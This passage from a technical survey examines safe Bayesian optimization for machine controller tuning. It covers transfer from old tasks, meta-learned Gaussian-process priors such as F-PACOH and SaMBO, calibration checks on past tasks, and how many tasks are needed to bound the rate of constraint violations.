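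The researchers also rescaled each synthetic function by its own mean and standard deviation over the domain before setting the safety limit at zero. This removes any constant offset between the tasks, so the experiments cannot represent a new machine that runs hotter than the old one at every setting and therefore has smaller safe regions. An engineer could not do the same rescaling without measurements from the unsafe part of the new machine's domain. On the Hartmann function, the source differs from the target only in four amplitudes, by at most 7 percent, so the dips stay in the same places.

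The published averages give a rough idea of how often the first distant test failed. On the one-dimensional samples, a run had 0.7 unsafe tests and found 0.79 additional regions on average. Any number of those unsafe tests could have been failed attempts to enter a new region, so the failure rate of such attempts could be anywhere from zero to almost half. The Branin results are more reassuring, with an average of 0.1 unsafe tests and one additional region per run, or at most about one failed entry for every ten successful ones. Those results come from five source functions, all of which had passed the overlap filter.

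Old data from the same machine raise a milder version of the problem, because the machine may have changed since. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduces TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that doesn't assume earlier safe settings are still safe. It requires a known limit L on how much q can change at any setting in one time step, and it subtracts L from the lower bound on q whenever it updates the safe set. If L is 0.05, a lower bound of 1 based only on old data falls to 0 after 20 steps. The safe set can therefore shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

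An engineer could apply the same idea to two machines by stating the largest difference in q that could occur between them anywhere. In the resonance example this difference is at least 1, because the band moves by 0.10 where q changes by 1 per 0.1 of speed. With a margin of 1, the old data would certify only speeds from 0.70 upwards, which is exactly where the new machine becomes safe. The largest difference is hard to know, because a small shift in a steep boundary changes q by a large amount, and this change cannot be measured in the seed region.

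Some methods reach distant regions without old data. In *Towards Safe Global Optimality in Robot Learning with GoSafe*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues search for the best controller beyond the region connected to the seed and demonstrate the algorithm on a real robot arm. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier version of GoSafe assumes that a system approaches danger slowly enough for a mechanism to stop it in time. Where this holds, a mistaken first test in a distant region ends in an interrupted run. The assumption may hold for a vibrating machine if a sensor can cut the motor as the amplitude builds up, but it probably doesn't hold for a drone that becomes unstable close to the ground.

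## Learning a Gaussian-process prior from many related tasks

A joint model of an old and a new machine keeps every old measurement and needs at least one number to describe how the two machines are related. This becomes awkward for a manufacturer that has tuned forty machines of the same type. Meta-learning instead fits the prior's mean function and kernel to the data from all the old tasks, then sets those data aside. Optimization on the new task starts from the learned prior and updates it only with measurements from that task.

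Most methods build both parts from neural networks. One network outputs the prior mean m(x). Another, the feature map Φ, turns each setting into a vector, and an ordinary squared-exponential kernel compares the vectors:

k(x, x′) = ν·exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖²/2ℓ²)

Two settings that Φ places close together are strongly correlated. The network can therefore give the model a long lengthscale where the old functions changed slowly and a short one where they changed quickly. If Φ halves the distances around the seed, a test there certifies settings twice as far away. That saves trials if the new machine is as smooth there as the old ones were. If it is less smooth, the engineer has in effect doubled the lengthscale by mistake, which raised the risk at the edge to 25 percent in the earlier example.

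The learned mean can have a larger effect. Where all the old machines had a comfortable margin, the prior may have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.2 before the new machine has run. Li and colleagues proved a limit on how far a safe set can extend from its data, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes a constant mean and a stationary kernel.

Setting the old data aside saves a lot of computation. With forty tasks of 200 measurements each, a joint GP has to factorize a matrix with 8,000 rows, while meta-learning factorizes forty matrices with 200 rows each, about 1,600 times less work. A joint model with a free correlation for every pair of tasks would also have to estimate 820 correlations once the new task is included. *SMOG* (2026), a joint model for problems with several objectives, restricts how tasks can be related so that the number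 of parameters grows linearly with the number of tasks.

The joint model has an advantage too, because it can rely on the old machine that most resembles the new one. A meta-learned prior contains only what the old tasks had in common, and it assumes that the new task comes from the same population.

### Why a good fit to a few tasks is overconfident

With few tasks, training the networks to maximize the marginal likelihood produces a prior that is too narrow. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that the prior assigns to the old measurements.

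Consider a single setting that n old machines have tested without noise. The prior with the highest likelihood has the average of the n results as its mean and their average squared deviation as its variance. With one old machine the variance is zero, so the model predicts with certainty that the next machine will give the same result. With several machines, the fitted variance is still too small on average, and the fitted mean has an error of its own. If q varies between machines as a Gaussian, the probability that a new machine falls below the fitted lower bound is

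P(t < −2√((n − 1)/(n + 1)))

where t follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and β is 2.

| Old machines | Probability that a new machine falls below the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 3.6% |
| 40 | 2.9% |
| Stated by the model | 2.3% |

Testing each old machine more often does not improve these numbers, because the relevant sample size is the number of tasks, and repeated tests of one machine give no information about how machines differ.

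Neural networks make the problem worse because they have thousands of parameters to fit instead of two. With three or four old tasks, the mean network can reproduce the average of the old functions in detail, leaving the kernel to account only for the small differences that remain. The likelihood also doesn't constrain the prior at settings that no old task tested, which after a series of safe searches include everything beyond the safety limit. The prior there depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate.

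### F-PACOH

Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, proposed a method called F-PACOH that keeps the learned prior close to a plain reference GP unless the old data justify a departure. The reference has a zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel. For n tasks with Tᵢ measurements in task i, the training minimizes

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ −(1/Tᵢ) ln Zᵢ + (1/√n + 1/(nTᵢ)) · E(KL) ]

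Here Zᵢ is the marginal likelihood of task i's data under the learned prior. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference GP to the learned one, which measures how much they differ. Each training step computes it at a newly drawn small set of inputs, and E(KL) is the average over such sets. At any finite set of inputs both GPs are multivariate Gaussians, so the divergence has an exact formula.

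In their later work on safe optimization, Rothfuss and colleagues use 20 inputs per step, ten from the old data and ten drawn uniformly from the whole domain. The random inputs protect a safe search because, at a setting far from all old tests, the likelihood contributes nothing and only the penalty acts, so the prior returns to the reference. If the reference mean lies at the safety limit, the lower bound there is −β√ν, and the algorithm cannot test the setting until measurements on the new machine justify it.

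The factor multiplying the divergence determines how much evidence is needed to justify a larger divergence. It depends mostly on the number of tasks. It is 0.22 for 20 tasks of 400 measurements and 0.16 for 40 tasks of 100, although the 40 tasks have half as many measurements in total. With 20 tasks, going from 100 to 200 measurements per task lowers it only from 0.2241 to 0.2239. The likelihood term gives a task with 400 measurements the same influence as one with 100, because each task's contribution is divided by Tᵢ.

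A factor of 0.22 may look like a mild penalty, but the divergence adds up over 20 inputs while the likelihood is an average per measurement. Suppose the learned prior can differ from the reference only in its kernel variance, by a factor c, and the old functions really have c₀ times the reference variance. Without noise, and writing w for the factor in front of the divergence, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

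½(ln c + c₀/c) + 10w(c − ln c)

The minimum satisfies c − c₀ + 20w(c² − c) = 0. The table gives the result when the true standard deviation is half the reference value.

| Old tasks, 100 measurements each | Penalty factor w | Learned standard deviation (reference 1, truth 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

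Even with 400 tasks, the standard deviation would fall only part of the way. So the method errs on the cautious side for the kernel variance, as long as the reference variance is large enough.

The penalty treats the learned mean differently. The mean adds half the smallest squared RKHS norm, under the reference kernel, of any function that passes through its values at the sampled inputs. This term is small for a mean that changes gently over a reference lengthscale and large for a jagged one, so the old tasks can probably shift the mean more easily than they can shrink the variance. If the new machine differs from the old tasks, the main concern is a mean that is too high.

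F-PACOH's predecessor, *PACOH* (2020), penalised the network weights instead of the predictions, using a Gaussian centred on zero. Pulling weights towards zero can pull the model towards long lengthscales, which is dangerous for a constraint. In the extreme case where every weight and bias in the feature map is zero, Φ gives the same vector for all settings, so the kernel treats them all as perfectly correlated. One safe, noise-free test would then certify the entire domain as safe.

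*DAC-MR* (2023), a paper on a competing form of regularization, objects that F-PACOH's reference still needs careful specification for each problem, and that the method takes too much computation with large networks. The second objection matters little in controller tuning, where the networks are small. Training networks with three layers of 32 units took three to four minutes on 16 processor cores. The first objection is more serious because an overconfident reference GP makes the penalty pull the learned prior towards overconfidence, most strongly when there are few tasks.

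In ordinary Bayesian optimization, F-PACOH outperformed the other meta-learning methods it was compared with. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* also reports gains in a lifelong setting, where tasks arrive one at a time and the prior has to improve as they come in. This resembles a workshop tuning one machine after another. The reference GP matters most in this setting, because the first few tasks provide almost no evidence about how machines vary.

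### From a learned prior to a safe search

SaMBO, the method that Rothfuss and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines F-PACOH with a safe search. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to SaMSBO, which handles uncertain task correlations. It has four steps:

1. Split the old records into measurements of f and measurements of q.
2. For each, choose the reference GP's lengthscale and variance so that its confidence intervals are as narrow as possible while still containing held-out old measurements often enough.
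3. Train one prior for f and another for q with F-PACOH.
4. Run SafeOpt or GoOSE on the new task, starting from a safe seed.

Because the priors are separate, the old data on performance cannot narrow the bounds on safety. The engineer still has to supply one setting, the noise level. The original F-PACOH learned it along with the networks, but SaMBO keeps it fixed because the reference settings from step 2 are valid only for the noise level used to choose them.

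They also rescale q without shifting it, dividing it by half the largest absolute value in the old data, so the safety limit stays at zero. This avoids the mistake of centring safe-only data on their own mean. The scale still comes from the old tasks, though. If q varies twice as much on the new machine, the kernel variance will be too small and the search will take steps that are too long.

SaMBO makes one change to GoOSE. A learned kernel has no single lengthscale, so SaMBO uses the slope of the posterior mean to estimate how steeply q can change. It uses this estimate only to decide which uncertified settings might still prove safe, so an error may waste trials but cannot add a setting to the safe set.

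### The experiments with SaMBO

Rothfuss and colleagues tested the method on two families of artificial functions and on a controller for a linear motion axis.

| Problem | Parameters tuned | Old tasks | Measurements per old task | Trials on each new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelback function with random sinusoids | 2 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Random Eggholder functions | 2 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Linear motion axis | 3 | 20 | 400 | 200 |

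The axis belongs to the Argus, a high-precision positioning system used to inspect silicon wafers. SaMBO tuned three gains of the axis's position and velocity controllers to reduce fluctuations in the position error while limiting vibration, measured from the frequency spectrum of the velocity error. The tasks were movements of different lengths, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, so SaMBO transferred knowledge between movements of one machine, not between machines.

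Rothfuss and colleagues simulated all the runs on the axis because they also wanted to run searches with unsafe kernel settings, which would have put the real machine at risk. The simulation included five resonances, a 2-millisecond delay and the motor's position-dependent force ripple.

They generated the old data by running SafeOpt on each task with cautious settings that they chose by hand. The method therefore still needs a hand-chosen prior, but for the earlier tasks instead of the new one. It also needs many earlier measurements, 4,000 for the Camelback problem and 8,000 for each of the others. On the axis, a measured movement lasts 1.2 seconds, so 8,000 real movements would take about two hours and forty minutes. Zhao and colleagues tuned a steering controller in 17 road tests, and collecting a comparable amount of data for it would be infeasible without simulation or a fleet of cars.

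For each problem, the researchers ran every method on at least four new tasks, with five random seeds per task. The baselines were SafeOpt and GoOSE with the reference GPs from step 2. The comparison is fair because SaMBO and the baselines all used the kernel settings chosen from old data and differed only in the meta-learned priors. SaMBO approached the optimum in far fewer trials on all three problems, and none of the searches violated the constraint.

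Published plots show the speed-up without a stated factor, but an additional experiment gives some idea of its size. On the Camelback problem, GoOSE with a plain GP was still more than 0.1 from the optimal value after 100 trials. SaMBO with GoOSE ended within roughly 0.02 of it, even with only 10 old tasks of 100 measurements each or 20 tasks of 50. Doubling the number of tasks improved the result much more than doubling the measurements per task, as expected from the penalty factor.

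The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it would be if every run were independent, because five seeds on the same task share a constraint function. The number of tasks is therefore a better guide to the risk on a new one. The three problems together include at least twelve new tasks. With no failures among twelve, the true failure rate per task could still be as high as 22 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The baselines had no violations either, which suggests that the reference GPs were conservative enough to leave some room for error.

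The test problems also suited the method. The new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones, with the same random parameters and safe seed. In the Camelback problem, Rothfuss and colleagues added a quadratic term to the constraint to keep most of the safe regions connected, so the search never had to rely on the learned prior alone to enter a distant region.

Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that SaMBO may fail to keep a search safe if it has too little data from earlier tasks, or if those tasks differ systematically from the new one. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained the meta-learned prior on only one source task, and it led to by far the largest share of unsafe tests on the Hartmann function and the two engines.

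The penalty factor for a single task is about 1, so the learned kernel variance must have stayed close to the reference. The learned mean may have contributed, but a more likely cause is that one task provides too little data to choose the reference itself. Rothfuss and colleagues also expect meta-learning to help less as the number of parameters grows, because the old data cover a smaller part of the domain and the learned prior resembles the reference GP over the rest. On the engines, with 500 old measurements in 13 dimensions, the learned prior would have resembled the reference almost everywhere, and any overconfidence in the reference would have directly affected the safe set.

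### Guarantees on regret

Most proofs for priors estimated from old tasks concern regret. *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior* (Wang, Kim and Kaelbling, 2018) assumes that the old functions and the new one are independent draws from the same unknown GP. In the simplest version, the domain is a finite list of settings, and every old function has a measurement at each of them. The prior can then be estimated without a neural network or kernel family, using the average of the N old functions as the mean and their sample covariance matrix as the kernel.

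After t trials on the new task, Wang and colleagues multiply the usual posterior variance by (N − 1)/(N − t − 1) to correct for having estimated the kernel from a limited sample. With 40 old functions and 20 trials, the correction slightly more than doubles the variance. Their exploration multiplier, which plays the role of β, also falls as N grows. At a failure probability of 5 percent, its value for the first trial is 8.9 with 40 old functions, 5.4 with 100 and 3.5 with 1,000. This is desirable for a safety method too, because the bounds automatically widen when there are few old functions from which to estimate the prior.

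The theorem requires N ≥ 4 ln(6/δ) + T + 2, where N is the number of old tasks, T the number of trials on the new task and δ the failure probability. With δ = 0.05, 20 trials require at least 42 old tasks and 100 trials at least 122. SaMBO's Camelback experiment, with 40 old tasks and 100 trials, would fall well short of this.

The result bounds only regret, so it does not carry over to a constraint, even with enough old functions. The estimator also needs old data at every setting. Wang and colleagues allow for gaps, for example after failed experiments, and fill them by matrix completion, which reconstructs missing entries from the pattern of the others. But if all the old searches were safe, the same settings will be missing from every task, and no completion method can recover a column with no entries.

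*Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018) presents ALPaCA, which learns features with a neural network and performs Bayesian linear regression on them. This is a GP whose kernel's rank is the number of features. Updates are fast, but with 16 features, 16 independent noise-free measurements determine the function everywhere. The model then has no uncertainty even at settings far from any test, however poorly the features describe the new machine there. Rothfuss and colleagues class ALPaCA with methods that learn a shared representation, and warn that these tend to overfit when there are few tasks.

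More recent work relaxes the assumption that all tasks are alike. *Clustering-based Meta Bayesian Optimization with Theoretical Guarantee* (2025) groups dissimilar old tasks into clusters, builds the prior as a weighted combination of them, and updates the weights as measurements from the new task arrive. In *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025) start with a list of candidate priors, and one of their two algorithms eliminates those that predict poorly. Both papers analyse regret. Eliminating a prior after a bad prediction is sensible when the prediction only wastes one trial, but when the prior models a safety constraint, the bad prediction may already have led to a violation.

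### Pretrained networks as priors

A newer approach, described in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), replaces the GP with a pretrained transformer called a prior-fitted network. Researchers draw many synthetic data sets from a chosen prior and train the transformer to predict held-out points from the rest of each data set. At test time, the network takes the new task's measurements as input and outputs an approximate posterior in one pass, without any fitting. The prior can be anything a program can sample from, including a simulator.

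*None To Optima in Few Shots* (2025) adapts this to source tasks. Its network learns first from a generic prior such as a GP, then from simulated optimization runs on those tasks. Like F-PACOH's reference GP, the generic stage gives the network something to fall back on, but a safe search would also need evidence that the network does fall back on it beyond the source data. F-PACOH's loss enforces this fallback by sampling random inputs throughout the domain.

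The network also approximates the posterior discretely, by assigning a probability to each of a series of bins. A safe set depends on the posterior's lower tail, around the worst 2 percent, where errors in a few small probabilities can move the bound. These errors would hardly affect a search for the optimum, so tests of ordinary optimization would be unlikely to reveal them.

The prior is also hard to correct once training has ended. *Anisotropic Trust Region Warping for Prior-Data Fitted Networks in Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) found that these networks predicted and optimized less well than a GP on functions whose lengthscales were well above the most common value in their training data. The paper rescales the inputs until the function matches the training prior, which is equivalent to adjusting the lengthscale without changing the network. For a constraint, a function rougher than the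 training data is the more dangerous mismatch, and choosing the rescaling from a few safe tests would face the same difficulty as refitting a lengthscale.

Some pretrained methods do not produce confidence bounds for individual settings. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains a network on synthetic functions to predict where the optimum lies, given the measurements so far. A safe search could use such a network only to propose candidates, as GoOSE does with an ordinary optimizer, and would need a separate model of q to decide whether to test them.

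*Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) applies pretraining to safe active learning by training a neural policy on simulated functions to choose the tests. The trained policy replaces the slow calculation of which test to run next, which matters when a machine can deliver measurements faster than a GP can process them. But if the simulated functions are smoother than the real constraint, the policy is trained on a safer problem than the real one and may choose tests too close to the safety limit.

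## Calibration on past tasks as evidence of safety on a new one

SaMBO falls back on a plain reference GP wherever the old tasks provide little evidence, so its safety depends largely on that GP's lengthscale and kernel variance. An engineer could choose both by maximizing the likelihood of the old data, but this often gives good predictions but unreliable intervals. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, interpolated a standard test function from 150 points and found that the maximum-likelihood settings gave accurate but poorly calibrated predictions. Rothfuss and colleagues instead test candidate settings by checking how often the resulting intervals would have been right on the old tasks.

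### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated if intervals with a given confidence level contain the truth at least that often, and sharp if its intervals are narrow. Suppose that q follows a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 across all the settings of a machine. A model that predicts exactly this distribution at every setting is perfectly calibrated, but with β = 2 its lower bound is −1 everywhere, so no setting qualifies as safe. A model that predicts 1 at every setting with a standard deviation of 0.01 is extremely sharp, and its lower bound is 0.98 everywhere. The algorithm may then test any setting, although 16 percent of them are unsafe.

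Widening all intervals by the same factor can restore calibration, but it makes some of them wider than necessary. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, show a GP whose 95 percent intervals contain less than 80 percent of the data, yet are far too wide in regions away from the data. A larger β would increase coverage but make those regions' intervals even wider, so they fit a separate set of kernel settings just for the intervals.

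In *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, Yuan and Doan (2024) trained a GP prior by likelihood alone on 2,000 random functions chosen to fit the kernel poorly. After 20 measurements of a new function, the 90 percent intervals contained the truth only 71 percent of the time. When they also required at least 90 percent coverage on the training functions, coverage on new ones rose to 99.9 percent. The second prior is calibrated but wider than it needs to be, so a safe search using it would need more trials.

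### The checks on old tasks

To score one pair of lengthscale and kernel variance, Rothfuss and colleagues go through the records of the old tasks as follows:

1. Condition the GP on the first t measurements of a task.
2. For each of 20 confidence levels, equally spaced from 0.8 to 1.0, compute the share of the task's later measurements that fall inside the interval. The check passes if the share is at least the confidence level.
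3. Repeat this for every t and every task, and again with each record in reverse order.
4. The calibration score is the share of checks passed. The sharpness score is the average predictive standard deviation at the later measurements.

They then look for the pair with the smallest average standard deviation among those with a calibration score of 1, meaning every check passed. For the objective f, where an error doesn't endanger the machine, a score of 0.95 is enough.

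Passing every check is a stricter requirement than calibration. When only one later measurement remains, it has to lie inside the 80 percent interval. A perfectly calibrated model's interval misses that measurement one time in five, so the model would pass this check on all of 20 independent tasks only about 1 percent of the time. The rule therefore tends to select wider intervals than calibration requires. This probably helps explain why SafeOpt and GoOSE had no violations in the SaMBO experiments when they used the reference GPs without meta-learning.

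In another respect, the checks are lenient. After the first of 400 measurements, the 95 percent level allows about 20 misses among the remaining 399, and all 20 can lie where the old search was expanding its safe set. The checks also ignore how far each miss fell outside the interval.

### Frontier search

Scoring one pair of lengthscale and variance takes thousands of GP fits, so Rothfuss and colleagues use a frontier search to score as few pairs as possible. The search relies on the rule that a shorter lengthscale or a larger variance raises both the calibration score and the average standard deviation.

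If the pair ℓ = 0.5, ν = 2 passes, every pair with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance should pass too, but with wider intervals, so the search can discard them all. If ℓ = 1, ν = 2 fails, every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance should also fail. The remaining candidates lie in a band between a staircase-shaped frontier of passing pairs and another of failing pairs. The search finds the widest rectangle in this band and considers its centre and the midpoints of two of its sides. It scores whichever of these points would shrink the rectangle most in the worse of the two outcomes, pass or fail.

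Halving the distance across a rectangle takes at most three trials. Reducing the distance between the frontiers to a fraction ε of its initial value therefore takes at most 3^⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ trials, which is of order (1/ε)^1.59. A regular grid needs (1/ε + 1)². For ε = 1/16, the search needs at most 81 trials and the grid needs 289. Rothfuss and colleagues stop after 20 trials, for which the theorem guarantees only ε = 1/4, but on the motion axis the search had by then come very close to the best safe pair. With 20 tasks of 400 measurements, the search took about a minute and a half on 16 processor cores.

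The monotonic rule is unproblematic for the kernel variance. For the lengthscale, Rothfuss and colleagues consider it proven for the average standard deviation but only an empirical regularity for the calibration score. Capone and colleagues, in the same 2023 paper, are more guarded even about the standard deviation. They can show that it falls as the lengthscale grows only up to a factor, or for very short and very long lengthscales, though they saw no exception in their experiments with squared-exponential kernels.

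Because the calibration rule can break down when the kernel variance is smaller than the variance of the data, Rothfuss and colleagues rescale the data and search only variances between 1 and 6. A breakdown would reduce sharpness more than safety, because the search returns a pair that has passed every check. The exception is the most cautious corner of the search range, which the search treats as safe without checking it.

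### The grid experiment

Rothfuss and colleagues tested the link between calibration and safety on the simulated motion axis. They ran GoOSE for 200 iterations with each pair of lengthscale and variance in a grid for the constraint model, and recorded the worst value of q and the total regret. No run violated the constraint when the pair had a calibration score of 1. The pair chosen by frontier search also had low regret.

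The experiment supports the strict threshold more than the score itself. On the plotted scale, the calibration scores across the grid range only from about 0.998 to 1, although the grid includes pairs whose runs broke the limit. A pair could therefore pass 99.8 percent of the checks and still be unsafe. The number of safe pairs is also a poor measure of the evidence, because neighbouring pairs are nearly the same model and all the runs used one simulated machine.

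### From calibration to safety

To conclude from these checks that a search on a new task will be safe, an engineer needs four premises:

- The new task comes from the same population as the old ones.
- The held-out measurements resemble the settings that the new search will choose.
- Coverage that is right on average is also right at the chosen settings.
- There are enough old tasks to reveal a failure that happens only occasionally.

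Rothfuss and colleagues warn about having too little data, or tasks that are "systematically different to the target task", but they give no figure for how much data is enough.

The old records cannot confirm that the new task comes from the same population, since they contain no data from it. Choosing the settings on the oldest tasks and checking them on the most recent ones would reveal a gradual drift, but not a sudden change such as a different motor. The movements of the simulated axis are a reasonable sample for another movement of similar length but a poor one for a heavier axis. Some methods, such as the one in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), adjust β during the search, but they become more cautious only after violations on the new machine.

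**Held-out and chosen settings.** Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, warn that a random held-out subset of the data does not represent the points an optimizer will query, because the optimizer looks for points better than those it has. This is called feedback covariate shift, in which the model itself causes the test inputs to have a different distribution from the earlier data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the same feedback in protein design, where a model may propose inputs at which its predictions look attractive but are untrustworthy.

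SaMBO's checks avoid part of this problem. An earlier safe search chose the settings for the later measurements in each record, so these measurements already favour uncertain settings and the edge of the safe set. But the earlier searches used cautious kernel hyperparameters. A sharper model certifies as safe settings that the earlier searches never reached, and a new search would tend to test those next.

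The bigger gap is that every old measurement is safe. A violation happens when the lower bound on q is at least 0 but the true q is below 0. Since no setting in the records has a q below 0, this error can't occur there, whichever kernel settings the engineer tries. The checks can only catch milder errors, such as a lower bound of 0.6 where the true q is 0.3. The engineer must then assume that the model errs in the same way beyond the safety limit as inside it. The problem is worse far from any measurement, where the reference GP predicts 0 with an interval symmetric around 0. All the old values lie in the upper half of that interval, so they don't test the lower half, which determines safety.

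Statisticians often correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the points chosen for testing. Stanton and colleagues do this in ordinary Bayesian optimization and report better coverage at the queried points, though they note that the formal guarantee does not apply to data from a sequential search. Reweighting cannot help beyond the safety limit, because a record of safe tests contains no data from there.

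If q were a draw from the GP, the algorithm's choice of settings would not harm calibration, because the posterior already accounts for the measurements that influenced the choice. But if the model is only calibrated on average, its errors can cluster at the settings the algorithm tends to choose.

Suppose the model's errors are 15 percent smaller than it predicts at 95 percent of the settings, and three times as large as it predicts at the other 5 percent, which lie in a strip near the safety limit. With β = 2, the lower bound fails at 2.1 percent of all settings, slightly below the nominal 2.3 percent, but at 25 percent of those in the strip. A search that is expanding its safe set might spend a third of its trials in the strip, and the bound would then fail in 9 percent of all its trials.

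*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that coverage at random points puts no limit on the failure rate at optimized ones. In its example, a setting has two coordinates u and v between 0 and 1. The true constraint is q = 1 − u − v, but the model predicts 1 − v, so it overstates safety by u. Subtracting a margin of 0.9 from the prediction gives a lower bound that holds at 90 percent of random settings, and the optimizer may then choose only settings with v up to 0.1. If the objective rewards large values of both coordinates, the optimizer picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, where q is −0.1. If it rewards a large v and a small u, the optimizer picks u = 0 and v = 0.1, where q is 0.9. Depending on the mix of objectives, anything from none to all of the chosen settings can be unsafe. Raising the coverage to 99 percent makes the violation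 smaller but no less frequent.

In their experiments, a margin that covered about 90 percent of random inputs covered as few as 17 percent of the optimizer's choices. They used the same margin at every input, whereas a GP's intervals widen away from the data, so a GP's coverage may well drop less. Their optimizer also solves each problem in one step, without learning from tests. The gap can therefore be this large, but the experiments don't measure it for SafeOpt.

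Instead of this premise, the proofs for SafeOpt-type algorithms require the much stronger condition that the confidence intervals hold for all settings and all rounds at once, as in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. Rothfuss and colleagues used 40,000 candidate settings for each task. A lower bound that holds at 97.7 percent of them can fail at about 900, and the search may test any of those. A bound that holds everywhere with 95 percent probability has no such failures in 95 percent of runs.

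Pion and Vazquez choose average coverage because an engineer can measure it, whereas the stronger bound depends on the RKHS norm, which no data set can confirm. A Gaussian prediction at a single untested setting gives every possible value a positive density, so one observation there can never refute it.

Thind and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate on the optimizer's own choices. They let the optimizer solve a sample of problems, check each answer against the true constraint offline, and certify a margin only if few enough answers fail. None of the certified margins they checked exceeded its permitted failure rate on new problems. For a safe search, the equivalent would be to replay the whole search on each old task with the proposed prior and count the tasks with a violation, as in the grid experiment. A replay needs the value of q wherever the search goes, which a simulator can supply but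 a file of old measurements cannot.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the other premises hold, and call a task a failure if a search with the chosen settings would test an unsafe setting on it. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent tasks all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

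If a method has no failures on 20 past tasks, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 14 percent. With 40 tasks the bound is 7 percent. At a rate of 14 percent, someone tuning seven new machines should expect a violation on about one of them. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at the same confidence level takes 299 tasks without a failure.

The axis data allow 319,200 checks (20 tasks × 399 splits × 20 levels × 2 orders), but these come from only 20 tasks.

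The calculation also assumes that the engineer fixed the kernel settings before looking at the tasks. SaMBO scores 20 pairs on the old tasks and keeps the sharpest one that passes, so a clean record is partly a result of the selection. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025), a paper on medical screening rules, analyses the same problem and shows that a bound with error probability δ for one fixed threshold can have an error probability of up to Lδ after a search over L thresholds. For 20 candidates and δ = 5 percent, Lδ is 100 percent, so in the worst case the bound gives no confidence. Restoring 95 percent confidence requires an error probability of 0.25 percent for each candidate, which doubles the number of tasks needed.

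| Old tasks, none failing | Highest compatible failure rate, settings fixed in advance | Same, best of 20 listed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 45% |
| 20 | 14% | 26% |
| 40 | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because neighbouring pairs tend to fail on the same tasks. An engineer with 40 tasks can avoid this problem by choosing the settings on 20 of them and checking them on the other 20. If none of those 20 fails, the limit is 14 percent without any correction.

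Yuan and Doan derive a bound for average coverage that also depends mainly on the number of tasks. For a prior fixed in advance, the bound is the coverage observed on n old tasks minus √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)) and a smaller term for the limited number of test points. It holds with probability 1 − 2γ. Suppose 20 tasks have 200 random test points each and the intervals contain the true value at every point. At 95 percent confidence, the bound then guarantees only 65 percent coverage on a new task. With 40 tasks it guarantees 75 percent, and with the 2,000 functions in their experiment, 96 percent. The bound is looser than the calculation above because it does not use the fact that there were no failures.

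These figures apply to independent tasks, but the 20 movements on the axis share one motor, one frame and one delay. They count as 20 tasks for predicting another movement on that axis. For predicting a movement on a second axis, they are closer to a single task, and one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

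## Guarding against a prior that turns out to be wrong

A safe search collects no data beyond the safety limit, so an engineer has to plan for the prior being wrong there. The usual precaution is to choose the GP's settings before the first trial and keep them unchanged. A review by Stenger and colleagues lists eight safe-optimization studies that did this. Four of them used short lengthscales with a Matérn kernel for fairly rough functions, which the review describes as the most common choice.

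There is little evidence behind this habit. For violations caused by misspecified settings, the review cites only the 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues on autonomous racing, which is one of the eight. The review gives no violation rate. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) cites two studies in which refitting the settings during a SafeOpt search led to violations. The two sets of citations may overlap. They support the claim that refitting can be dangerous, but they don't show that fixed settings are safe.

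As a compromise, the software could refit only in the cautious direction, shortening lengthscales and raising the kernel variance but never the reverse. This would stop a bad fit from suddenly enlarging the safe set, as long as the prior mean doesn't already certify untested settings. It would not help with the first step from the seed, which depends only on the initial lengthscale. Other protections replace part of the prior with a different assumption.

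### Widening the bounds for a limited error

Sometimes an engineer can say roughly how wrong the kernel might be. If the lengthscale or the task correlation lies in a known range, the scaled standard deviations of Capone and colleagues and of SaMSBO cover that range. A more general error is a part of q that the kernel cannot represent. Write

q(x) = g(x) + u(x)

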